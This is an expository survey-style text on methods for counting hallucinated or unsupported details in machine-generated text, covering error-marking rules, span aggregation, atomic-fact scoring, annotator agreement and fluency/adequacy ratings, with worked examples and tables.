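The rule can leave the type of error undecided. If the sentence gives Baker 20 points and 6 rebounds, the annotator can correct the name and one number, or leave the name and correct both numbers. Either way there are two errors. Annotators of the larger collection of stories in Thomson and Reiter (2021, *Generation Challenges*) also followed an order of priority, with names first and numbers second, so they would correct Baker's name and one number.

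Longer sentences make the smallest set of errors hard to find. One generator credited a nonexistent player, "Dwyane Dragic" of the Raptors, with a long string of statistics. Two annotators took him to be Goran Dragic, who played for the other team, and found seven errors. The third took him to be Lou Williams of the Raptors and found nine. Seven is correct under the rule, but the annotators had to compare several players' statistics to find it.

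The rule also makes the count depend on luck. If an invented set of statistics happens to match a teammate's, it counts as one wrong name, but a set that matches nobody's can count as one error per statistic, even though the generator may have been equally prone to inventing details in both cases.

The rule does not clearly settle how to count errors involving pronouns. In "The Hawks won, and they scored 98 points", both claims are true of the Rivers and false of the Hawks. Correcting "Hawks" to "Rivers" also corrects "they", which suggests one error. However, the sentence makes two false claims, and if the generator had repeated the team's name, an annotator would have marked it twice. Thomson and Reiter list this as something their guidelines should clarify. They found a similar problem in a text that said a player "led the bench" when he had started the game and played badly. Some annotators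 marked one error, and others marked two because he was neither a leader nor on the bench.

A nonsensical sentence may have no definite number of errors. In one story, a player gave his team "a commanding Game 1 loss" late in the game, and the sentence went on to describe a playoff series, although the game was not a playoff. An annotator can't work out the fewest corrections without knowing what the sentence was supposed to mean. Thomson and Reiter considered a "nonsense" category but decided against it, partly because they found it hard to define.

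Merging the marks removes some of these disagreements. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023), a curator does the merging. If one annotator marks Baker's name and another marks his two numbers, the curator treats these as the same error and lists one wrong name, noting that two annotators found the problem. The guidelines don't allow marks to overlap, so when a player's name seemed both wrong and misleading in context, annotators sometimes marked the forename as one type of error and the surname as another.

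### Errors in machine and human stories

Thomson and colleagues applied the method to 90 machine-written stories, 30 from each of three generators, and then checked the resulting list of 1,836 errors. They accepted 1,040 without further review because all three annotators had marked the same words and chosen the same category. The three annotators and a fourth person judged the other 796, and at least three of the four confirmed 759 of them. The original annotators were not told what they had marked before.

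Few of the listed errors are therefore false alarms, but it is harder to tell how many errors are missing from the list. Each annotator alone found 82–87% of the listed errors, and any two together found at least 95%. The figure for pairs is high almost by design, because an error was listed only if at least two of the three annotators had found it, and any pair includes at least one of them. Errors that all three missed do not lower any of these figures.

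Planted errors provide a more independent test. Thomson and colleagues inserted 355 errors into 40 stories written by journalists, for example by swapping players' names, changing numbers by about 30% or replacing "win" with "loss". Of these errors, 94% were each found by at least two annotators. But the planted errors were deliberately simple, and people may find such errors easier to judge than a generator's own. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), a study of image descriptions, found that annotators agreed more about errors people had invented than about those in randomly chosen model output.

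The journalists' stories also contained 63 real errors, or 1.58 per story, which surprised the researchers. In one story, the reporter wrote that a player was on court for 43 minutes instead of 34 and called a star's teammates "ice cold" when two of them had shot fairly well. In 2020, Thomson and Reiter suggested that a publishable sports story should contain fewer than one error, a standard the journalists' stories did not meet on average.

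The journalists' figure of 1.58 errors per story leaves out another 3.25 claims per story that the annotators could not check. Thomson and colleagues point out that these claims may well be true, because journalists have first-hand information and historical knowledge. The published totals for machine stories include uncheckable claims. Without them, the three generators made 16.0, 17.9 and 23.3 errors per story, 10 to 15 times as many as the journalists.

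### Using the marks to test an automatic score

A list of marked errors can show which errors an automatic checker misses. Thomson and Reiter used their 2020 list to test an extended version of the extraction program from the 2017 basketball study. The program compares names and numbers in a report with the data table, and it found only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors. It can't detect other types of error, so it found about a quarter of all the errors. It also raised false alarms, as 43% of the number errors and about 25% of the name errors it reported were not on the annotators' list.

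Even these figures somewhat overstate the program's performance, because Thomson and Reiter counted a match when the program flagged several numbers and the annotators had marked one wrong name.

Researchers had reported scores above 90% from this program for some basketball generators. A generator can score that high and still make many errors because the program checks only the facts it extracts. For example, the program missed a false claim that the Raptors had outscored the Heat 64–52 in the first half, since the table gives points by quarter. If annotators had counted errors without marking them, the totals might have shown that people found more errors than the program did, but not that the errors it missed included half-time scores.

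The larger collection was used to test methods from four teams. The best automatic method found 69% of the 622 errors in the 30 test stories, and 76% of the errors it reported were real. Another team, which had a person check a program's suggestions, reached 84% and 88%. Eighty-four of the errors were missed by all three fully automatic entries, and most of these involved complex claims. To check that someone was "the only other" player to reach double figures, for example, a program needs every teammate's score and a record of which players the story has already mentioned.

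Developers can also use the marks to decide what to fix. In the 60 stories that the teams received for training, annotators found 162 wrong team names and 128 wrong days of the week. According to Thomson and Reiter, many of the name errors came from announcements of the next game, for which the generators had no data. Developers could remove these errors by leaving out the announcements, but not by making the generators copy more accurately from the table. Researchers can also use the corrections to weight errors later. Thomson and colleagues note that if a player took 9 rebounds, reporting 10 may be worse than reporting 8, because 10 can earn a "double-double", a term for reaching double figures in two statistics.

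### Marking the output of language models

The same kind of marking works on text by large language models, although it takes no less work. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) asked two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to summarize each of 30 basketball games from a play-by-play log, with each log given in three formats. Their annotation of the 180 summaries found 3,312 errors.

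| Format of the log | Llama, errors per 100 words | Qwen, errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table with one row per play | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON, with a label for every item | 2.17 | 2.14 |

For comparison, the 418 errors from 2020 come to 6.9 per 100 words, though the generators that made them worked from tables of totals rather than logs of more than 450 plays.

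The definition of an error had also changed. Sundararajan and colleagues divided word errors into objective ones, such as calling a jump shot a layup, and subjective ones, such as calling a play a "pivotal moment". They counted both kinds, although they do not consider the subjective ones factual errors. They also marked claims that they could not confirm from the game's records, such as a team's third straight victory, even if other sources might have shown whether the claims were true.

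Each summary took 30 to 60 minutes to mark, and one qualified annotator withdrew because of the time involved. One of the researchers marked all 180 summaries, and a second person independently marked only nine of them. On those nine, one annotator found 161 errors and the other found 178, but only 151 were the same. The totals differ by 17 even though the annotators disagreed about 37 errors, because the errors one missed partly offset the errors the other missed. Both annotators marked 96% of the errors in numbers that either one marked, compared with 57% for objective words and 31% for subjective words.

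Disagreement on this scale is too small to explain the threefold difference between the original log and JSON. The finding that Qwen produced about twice as many unsupported opinions as Llama is less certain because it depends almost entirely on one person's judgement in the category where the two annotators agreed least. The more recent *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) had three experienced researchers mark each output independently, and described the task as too complex for crowd workers.

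### Combining marks character by character

A project in many languages would have difficulty providing a curator to compare every set of marks by hand. In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) instead used a formula to combine the marks for Mu-SHROOM, a collection of language-model answers in 14 languages. They wrote questions about Wikipedia pages, collected answers from 38 models and mostly chose answers that appeared to contain errors. At least three annotators compared each answer with the page and marked whatever the page did not support, without sorting the errors into types.

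Mu-SHROOM's annotators had to mark the fewest characters that someone would need to change or delete to make the answer correct. This rule resembles Thomson and Reiter's but can lead annotators to mark different text. In "Baker scored 20 points and took 5 rebounds", Thomson and Reiter's annotators would mark the name, which is one error and five characters. Annotators who applied the Mu-SHROOM rule literally would mark the numbers, which are two errors but only three characters.

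Suppose three annotators object to the sold-out crowd in the Adams sentence. One marks "before a sold-out crowd" (23 characters including spaces), another "a sold-out crowd" (16), and the third only "sold-out" (8). Vázquez and colleagues combine such marks in two ways. The first keeps every character that more than half of the annotators marked, which gives "a sold-out crowd". The second scores each character by the share of annotators who marked it, so "before" gets one third, "crowd" two thirds and "sold-out" 1.

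They measure agreement by overlap. If there are n annotators, |Cᵢ| is the number of characters that annotator i marked, and |C| is the number that at least one annotator marked, then

agreement = (|C₁| + … + |Cₙ|) / (n × |C|)

For the sold-out crowd, this is (23 + 16 + 8) / (3 × 23), or 0.68, although all three annotators would count one error. Overlap can also be high when the counts differ. If a report gives the score as 102–95 instead of 98–91, one annotator might mark the whole score as one error and another might mark each number separately. Their agreement is (6 + 5) / (2 × 6), or 0.92, but the first has counted one error and the second has counted two. Overlap therefore doesn't measure agreement on the count.

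On the main test answers, agreement ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. Spanish and Chinese were also low, at 0.51 and 0.58, and the other ten languages were between 0.71 and 0.81. These figures exaggerate the differences between languages because the formula depends on the number of annotators. If no two annotators mark any of the same characters, agreement is 1/n, which is 0.33 for three annotators and 0.08 for twelve. Most languages had three annotators per answer, Spanish had six, and some English answers had as many as twelve. Agreement in English, Spanish and Chinese rose when Vázquez and colleagues recalculated it with fewer annotators, but they concluded that the number of annotators did not explain the whole gap. The English and Chinese annotators also had no briefing session, and each marked only about 20 answers.

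The 43 teams that entered the competition built programs to find the unsupported characters. The main score was the number of characters marked by both the program and the majority of annotators, divided by the number marked by either. A program that marked "sold-out crowd" would score 14/16, or 0.88, against the majority's "a sold-out crowd". A second score was the correlation between the probability the program gave each character and the share of annotators who had marked it. The two scores could differ greatly. The best Spanish entry scored 0.53 for overlap but only 0.01 for correlation.

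Annotators disagree partly about where marks should begin and end. *Enoki* (2026) reports, with examples from Mu-SHROOM, that annotators often mark a whole phrase containing an error instead of the smallest wrong part. In *RAGTruth* (2024), another collection of marked answers, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but only 78.8% of spans. Annotators also disagree about whether there is an error at all. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), the forerunner of Mu-SHROOM, annotators gave a single verdict on each text and were split on 29–32% of the texts.

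Annotators can agree that a text is wrong and still count very different numbers of errors in it. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, a model was asked in French what the black sheep in a photograph was doing, and it answered in two sentences that the sheep was grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked this as invented, but one marked four stretches, another marked two, and the third marked the whole answer as a single stretch. By the Mu-SHROOM formula, their agreement is still about 0.73, higher than for English, Spanish or Chinese. Keeping only the characters that at least two of them marked leaves two stretches, separated only by the full stop and space between the sentences.

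## Choosing the unit: whole text, sentence or single fact

Researchers often report unsupported details as a rate, the share of units that contain at least one. The unit can be the whole text, the sentence or the atomic fact, and Qi and colleagues find no agreed scheme for choosing among the units in use. In the sentence about Adams, the Rivers and the Hawks, three of the six facts are unsupported, so the rate is 100% if the unit is the sentence and 50% if it is the fact.

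The rates differ more in longer texts. Suppose the Adams sentence opens a report of five sentences, each stating six facts, and the table supports everything in the other four. Annotators would then mark the whole text (100%), one of the five sentences (20%) or three of the 30 facts (10%) as unsupported. If the three unsupported details were in separate sentences, the sentence rate would be 60% and the other two rates would not change.

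| Unit | All three details in one sentence | One detail in each of three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Sentence | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Atomic fact | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

Removing two of the three unsupported details would leave the whole-text rate at 100%. Only the fact rate directly tracks the number of errors, and only if annotators agree on how many facts the text contains.

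### Splitting sentences into facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built a widely used measure on the atomic fact. A text's score is the share of its facts that a chosen body of knowledge supports:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ [C supports a]

Here y is the text, A is the list of its facts, |A| is their number, and C is the body of knowledge. The bracket equals 1 if C supports the fact a and 0 otherwise.

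A system's score is the average of f over all the texts it wrote, leaving out prompts it declined to answer. Each text therefore counts equally, however long it is. If one text has 10 facts, all supported, and another has 40 facts, half of them supported, the average is 75%. Pooling the 50 facts would give 60%.

Min and colleagues tested the measure on biographies of 183 people written by three systems of the time. The systems received only a name, so there was no source document, and annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list of facts for each biography, and annotators revised it. Other annotators labelled each fact supported, not supported or irrelevant. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 88–96% of the facts, depending on the system. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

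ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. A yes-or-no verdict on a mixed sentence hides either its errors or its correct facts. A third label, "partly supported", would be subjective, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of the method, cites this as a reason to use smaller units.

The published scores also depend on the treatment of irrelevant facts, such as those the search-based system PerplexityAI copied from unrelated pages. Min and colleagues' percentages for each label imply that these facts stay in the denominator, so an irrelevant fact lowers the score as much as a false one. Leaving them out would change the scores roughly as follows.

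| System | Facts per biography | Published score | Without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 71.5% | 85% |

How a sentence is split also changes the rate. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) divides sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which is quicker than listing facts but leaves larger pieces. For the Adams sentence, that rule gives "Adams scored 22 points", "took 5 rebounds" and a long third piece with both the injuries and the crowd. An annotator who wanted the smallest possible units could instead split the score of 98–91 into one fact for each team's points.

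| Way of splitting the Adams sentence | Units | Unsupported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| At conjunctions | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Six facts | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Six facts, with the score as two facts | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| The same seven, plus "Adams played in the game" | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| The same eight, plus "A crowd watched the game" | 9 | 4 | 44% |

The text and the table of statistics are the same in every row. Real studies differ by similar amounts. Krishna and colleagues estimate that their rule yields two or three units for a one-sentence news summary of about 24 words, while ChatGPT's biography sentences averaged about 20 words and 4.4 facts. Rates from two studies therefore can't be compared unless both split sentences in the same way.

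Atomic facts must also make sense on their own, so whoever splits the text has to replace pronouns with names. A single error can then be counted several times. The sentence that credits Baker with Adams's points and rebounds counts as one error, a wrong name, under Thomson and Reiter's rule of fewest corrections, but it splits into two false facts.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their score: nobody can reasonably dispute whether a fact is supported, all facts matter equally, and the body of knowledge does not contradict or repeat itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come close to meeting the assumptions. But when they examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, five were subjective statements, one involved an inconsistency within Wikipedia, and three were annotators' mistakes.

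The share of supported facts also doesn't show how many errors a text contains. In a larger comparison using an automatic version of the score, the small models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored around 40%. Vicuna's biographies averaged 46 facts and Alpaca's 17, so a typical Vicuna biography would contain about 27 unsupported facts and a typical Alpaca biography about 10. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of unanswered prompts alongside the score.

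### Agreement between annotators, and the cost of small units

Krishna and colleagues tested whether annotators agree more when they judge smaller units. They had surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that only 44 reported human evaluation of such summaries. Of these, 37 asked for a judgement of the whole summary and six used smaller units. None had justified the choice by comparing the two methods.

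The experiment covered 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and some by neural systems. Three annotators rated the overall faithfulness of each summary. Three annotators also judged whether each unit of the same summaries was supported, and the score was the share of supported units. The table gives the standard deviation of the three annotators' scores, with all scores converted to a 100-point scale.

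| Summaries | Overall rating | Unit by unit |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods put the systems in the same order, but the unit-by-unit scores gave more precise estimates from the same number of summaries.

Part of the improvement comes from averaging. Someone who judges 25 units will make some mistakes in each direction, and these partly cancel out, while a mistake in a single rating has nothing to offset it. A small spread also doesn't prove that annotators reject the same units. Agreement on individual units was good for the stories, where all three annotators agreed on 82% of units and Fleiss' kappa was 0.74, and weaker for the biomedical articles, at 74% and 0.53.

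The two tasks also differed in more than the unit. Different people did them, and the overall ratings of the stories came from an earlier study. The people judging units also saw highlighted passages of the source that a program had picked out as relevant. So the experiment supports smaller units, but they may not explain the whole fall from 14.0 to 7.8.

Judging a text unit by unit is slow. In a separate test with planted errors, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per unit, and 116 seconds for each of the first five, while they were getting to know the story. At 41 seconds per unit, a summary of 25 units would take about 17 minutes per annotator, or more than 50 minutes in total for three. Automatic highlighting shortened the first five judgements to 85 seconds each but raised the overall median to 48 seconds, and accuracy stayed about the same.

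Annotators can save time by judging a random half of the units. Krishna and colleagues found that this ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as judging every unit did (Kendall's tau of 0.78–0.89), but increased the spread between annotators by 30–40%. For the biomedical articles, judging 30% or less of the units gave a larger spread than one overall rating. Sampling is also a poor way to look for rare errors. If a summary has one bad unit, an annotator who judges half of the units has a 50% chance of not seeing it.

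### Whether one bad sentence makes a summary unfaithful

By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is. If faithful sentences are labeled 1 and unfaithful ones 0, the summary's label is the minimum of its sentence labels. A summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one is therefore labeled 0, although the mean of its sentence labels is 0.67. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) ask whether people who judge whole summaries apply this strict rule or accept a summary when most of it is faithful.

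Zhang and colleagues studied datasets that have one label per summary and none per sentence, so they had five open language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge each sentence against the source document. They then compared the minimum and the mean of the model's verdicts as predictions of the human label.

The test relies on a proof about correlations. Suppose a summary has M sentences, each faithful with probability p independently of the others, and a model judges all of them correctly. If people apply the strict rule, the minimum matches their labels exactly and has a correlation of 1. The squared correlation of the mean is lower:

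ρ² = M pᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + p + … + pᴹ⁻¹)

With three sentences and p = 0.9, ρ is about 0.95. A mean that fits as well as the minimum, or better, therefore suggests that people did not apply the strict rule. However, the models' mistakes affect the minimum more than the mean. If a model wrongly flags one sentence in a summary of three good ones, the minimum falls from 1 to 0, but the mean falls only to 0.67. The proof therefore holds only if the models' error rate is below a threshold, which differs between datasets.

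The next table gives the correlations for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, and the number of models for which the mean fitted better than the minimum.

| Benchmark | Texts | Sentences per text | Minimum | Mean | Mean fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 models |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
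| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The results for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm are tentative. When Zhang and colleagues used the models' probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the mean fitted better for four of the five models on AggreFact-CNN but only two on DiverSumm. They also point out that a small lead for the mean does not rule out averaging in the human labels. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN with perfect sentence verdicts, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule.

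They also looked for individual mistakes, calling a summary suspicious if it was labelled faithful but all five models rejected at least one of its sentences. This applied to 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. One of the researchers reread the rejected sentences in up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark and confirmed that most were unfaithful: 10 of 13 in AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 in AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 in DiverSumm and 24 of 27 in HaluEval.

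This is good evidence that summaries labelled faithful can contain errors, but weaker evidence that annotators average over sentences. Suppose an annotator counts a summary as unfaithful if it has any bad sentence, but overlooks 40% of bad sentences. That annotator would label 40% of summaries with one bad sentence faithful, but only 6% of those with three. The labels would then partly follow the sentence average, even though the annotator never intended to give partial credit.

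The two benchmarks with unanimous results each have their own problems. HaluEval treated 10,000 news summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write a false counterpart for each, so its labels do not come from people judging summaries. Some of the supposedly faithful summaries contain stray website text, such as links to other stories, which the review counted as confirmed errors. In AggreFact-Other, many texts are answers to questions, and the sentence splitter often broke them into fragments. The researcher who checked a sample excluded 54% of its sentences as fragments or unclear. Only 4% of the 25 texts in that sample mixed good and bad sentences according to the researcher, compared with 47% of the whole benchmark according to the models. Minimum and mean differ only for mixed texts, so much of the gap on this benchmark probably depends on model verdicts that a person would disagree with.

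The study's main weakness is its reliance on model judges. Zhang and colleagues estimated the models' error rates from 100 texts they labelled themselves. On AggreFact-CNN, the proof requires an error rate below 17.5%. The estimates were 12–16%, but their 95% confidence intervals reached 22–26%. Zhang and colleagues state in the main text that these intervals are below the threshold, which is inconsistent with their detailed figures. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, the proof only requires an error rate below 50%.

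Labels for single sentences can hide errors in the same way. Zhang and colleagues took two datasets in which people had judged each sentence, had a model split each sentence into about five facts, and repeated the comparison. The mean fitted better in all ten combinations of model and dataset. One sentence that people had accepted misnumbered a resolution as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. But when the researchers reread 20 accepted sentences in which all five models had rejected a fact, they confirmed an error in only nine. Smaller units can expose hidden errors, but they also give model judges more chances to raise false alarms.

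A safer way to get a strict whole-text rate is to have people judge each sentence or fact and then give the text the lowest of those scores, without asking them for an overall verdict.

### From a sentence rate to a text rate

Many texts can contain an unsupported detail even when only a small share of sentences do. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check notes on medical consultations, most of them written by GPT-4 from transcripts. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the transcript gave no evidence for it, and as a major one if the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

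The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%), and 84 of these were major. One major hallucination, described in the study's preprint by Asgari and colleagues, was an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned. A minor one was an assessment of a chronic cough that the doctors considered accurate but did not find in the transcript.

The 450 notes averaged 28.9 sentences. If each sentence has a probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others, a note with n sentences contains at least one such sentence with probability

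P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0147 and n = 28.9, this is 1 − 0.9853²⁸·⁹, or about 35%. So an error rate of about one sentence in 68 means roughly one note in three contains an error. For major errors alone, p is 0.0065, and about 17% of notes contain one.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands a consultation may write several wrong sentences about it. When errors cluster, the same total affects fewer notes than the formula predicts. The totals alone allow a wide range for the share of notes affected. If no note had more than one bad sentence, 191 of the 450 notes would be affected, or 42%. If the errors filled whole notes of average length, only seven would be affected, or under 2%.

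The published figures show some clustering. The notes came from 18 experiments with 25 notes each, and 54 of the 191 hallucinations came from a single experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Applying the formula separately to that experiment and to the other 17, with the same average note length, gives about 89% and 28% of notes affected, or 31% overall. Clustering within the notes of each experiment would lower this estimate further. Counting the affected notes directly would make the assumption unnecessary.

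The 1.47% pools experiments that used different instructions and procedures, so it is not the error rate of any one system. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's. One of the best experiments had three hallucinations in 25 notes, so at most 12% of its notes were affected. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company that developed the system, and they tested only one language model.

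Readers need to know the unit to compare published rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates in this field. The lower figure matches the sentence rate of Asgari and colleagues. If the 35% estimate is roughly right, the rate for the same material counted by whole notes would be more than 20 times higher.

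### Matching the unit to the purpose

For comparing systems, single facts are usually the best unit. Whole-text rates can't separate weak systems, because nearly every text contains an error. The basketball generators that Thomson and colleagues tested made 16 to 23 errors per story, so all three would probably have scored close to 100%. Sentence rates make a system look better if its errors are concentrated in a few long sentences. A comparison by single facts is fair only if the researcher uses the same procedure to split every system's texts and also reports the number of facts per text. When the text should convey every fact in the source, the researcher can instead divide by the number of source facts. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of texts, since facts from the same text are often wrong together. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole summaries when they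 calculate the uncertainty of the models' error rates.

Decisions about release should be based on the whole text, because that is what a doctor or a newspaper reader receives. If errors in different sentences were independent, keeping the share of 29-sentence notes with any unsupported sentence below 5% would require a sentence rate below about 0.18%, or one in 560. A hospital might reasonably apply the limit only to major errors. It would also have to count omissions, since the doctors in the clinical study found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. Sentences are a sensible unit for collecting the judgements behind such a decision when errors are rare and annotators are expensive. At 4.4 facts per sentence, the doctors would have had to check about 57,000 facts instead of 12,999 sentences.

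Developers who want to fix errors need annotators to judge single facts or mark words in the text. Min and colleagues used verdicts on single facts to show that accuracy fell towards the end of a biography, and that ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. But a list of false facts can overstate how many repairs are needed, as it would for the Baker sentence, so each fact should stay linked to the words it came from.

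## How counts compare with fluency and adequacy ratings

Researchers have traditionally evaluated generated text by having people rate its fluency and adequacy, and many studies report only these ratings. A generator can score well on both and still invent details.

### What each rating measures

A fluency rating depends on the text alone, so raters don't need the source. In *RankME*, for example, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) ask raters whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence.

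Some errors still lower fluency ratings because they make a sentence sound odd. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020) gives the example "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", which has a person's name where a length should be. Fluency ratings don't capture errors that read naturally, such as a runway length of 3,000 metres in place of 2,900.

Adequacy ratings take the source into account, but researchers define adequacy differently. Novikova and her colleagues ask whether the sentence provides all the useful information in the source. That question covers only omissions, so a sentence that includes every fact and adds three invented ones could get the top rating. Rebuffel and colleagues use "adequacy" to mean that the text contains nothing absent from the source, and call completeness "coverage". In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, Markle, Iranmanesh and Wein (2025)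 combine omissions and additions in a single scale of 1 to 4, where a text gets a 3 if it preserves most of the meaning "with a little information missing or added".

Suppose one generator writes "Adams scored 20 points as the Rivers beat the Hawks 98–91", and another writes "Adams scored 20 points and took 5 rebounds as the Rivers beat the Hawks 98–91 before a sold-out crowd". The table of statistics includes the win, the score, the 20 points and the 5 rebounds, but not the attendance.

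| Measure | Output without the rebounds | Output with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Full marks | Full marks |
| Adequacy on the scale of Markle and colleagues | 3 | 3 |
| Adequacy as completeness | Below the top | Top |
| Omitted facts | 1 | 0 |
| Unsupported details | 0 | 1 |

If one generator added an unsupported detail to every text and another omitted a fact from every text, both could average 3 on a four-point adequacy scale. A developer who stopped a generator from inventing details but made it omit facts instead would then see no change in its average rating. If raters judged only completeness, the rating would fall. Separate counts of unsupported details and omissions would show both changes.

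The result also depends on what raters compare the text with. Markle and colleagues show raters a human-written reference text instead of the source. If a journalist's reference mentions the sold-out crowd, the output that mentions the crowd matches it completely and gets a 4, while the other output now lacks two details.

### Ratings and added information in one survey

Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020), in *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, collected ratings and a simple record of added information for the same sentences. Five systems generated English from 100 Abstract Meaning Representations (AMRs), which are graphs that record the concepts in a sentence and how they relate but leave out features such as tense. Annotators also judged the original human sentences without knowing which they were.

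Nine annotators trained in AMR took part, and two judged each sentence. They first saw only the sentences and rated fluency with a slider that ran from 0 to 100 but showed no numbers. They then saw the graph as well and rated adequacy with a similar slider. They could also tick boxes to report that information was missing, that the sentence added information, or that they could not understand it. Manning and colleagues did not show a reference text because it might have biased annotators towards its wording.

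Manning and colleagues first tried the method in a pilot with 25 sentences and three annotators. The Spearman correlation between fluency and adequacy, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.68 in the pilot and 0.58 in the main survey. They conclude that annotators could largely judge the two qualities separately, although sentences nobody can understand score badly on both.

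Agreement between annotators varied with the type of judgement. The table gives averages over pairs of annotators.

| Judgement | Measure of agreement | Pilot | Main survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Spearman correlation | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Adequacy | Spearman correlation | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Cannot understand | Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Missing information | Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Added information | Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.35 |

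The two measures are not directly comparable. Among the tick boxes, annotators agreed least about added information in both surveys. In the main survey, kappa for this box ranged from −0.02 to 0.64 across pairs of annotators. Manning and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unclear guidelines. At least one annotator sometimes ticked the box when a sentence was not in the present tense, because the graph specifies no tense.

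The next table names each system after its lead developer and gives the percentage of judgements in which annotators ticked each box.

| Sentences by | Fluency | Adequacy | Missing information | Added information | Cannot understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konstas | 78.1 | 81.5 | 34.5% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Zhu | 71.6 | 74.1 | 36.0% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| Ribeiro | 67.1 | 64.4 | 47.0% | 31.5% | 19.5% |
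| Guo | 62.1 | 68.5 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Manning | 36.9 | 54.1 | 17.5% | 9.0% | 57.5% |
| Human authors | 87.6 | 93.7 | 4.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

AMR annotators had drawn the graphs from the human sentences, so those sentences should add nothing except features such as tense. The 10% for the human sentences is therefore a rough estimate of how often annotators ticked the box when nothing had been invented, and the 12% for Konstas is barely higher.

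Manning's system, which relies on handwritten rules, came last on both ratings but had the lowest share of added information, at 9%. It often leaves out small words and produces sentences such as "Thank you read" where others wrote "thank you for reading". The 9% may be too low, because annotators could not understand the system's output in more than half of their judgements, and they can hardly recognise an addition in a sentence they don't understand.

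The five systems' adequacy ranks are almost unrelated to their ranks on added information. The Spearman correlation between high adequacy and few additions is −0.1, and it rises to 0.8 without Manning's system. Adequacy can therefore be a fair guide to additions among systems of a similar type, but it can mislead when the comparison includes a system that adds little but writes clumsily. With so few systems, neither correlation is a firm estimate.

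Low ratings also coincided more often with omissions than with additions. Manning and colleagues found 139 sentences that both annotators had rated low for adequacy. Both annotators reported missing information in 51 of these sentences and added information in only 25. They both rated 116 sentences low for fluency, and both reported added information in only 6 of those. In one of the worse additions, Ribeiro's system put "prostitution" where the source had plague, in a sentence about a laboratory that stores deadly bacteria.

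### Fewer inventions at the cost of fluency

Ratings are useful alongside a count because a generator can reduce its unsupported details by writing worse text. Rebuffel and colleagues found this in an experiment with WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia fact boxes and article openings. They used a program to estimate which words of each training text the fact box did not support, deleted those words, and trained an ordinary neural generator on the rest.

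They compared this generator with two that learned from the full texts, an existing one and one of their own design. In their design, one part of the network handles the supported words during training and another handles the unsupported ones. The part for unsupported words has little influence when the generator writes. Sixteen annotators judged texts for 300 fact boxes.

| Texts by | Fluent or mostly fluent | Nothing beyond the fact box | Fact-box entries expressed |
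|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 98.7% | 32.0% | 4.47 |
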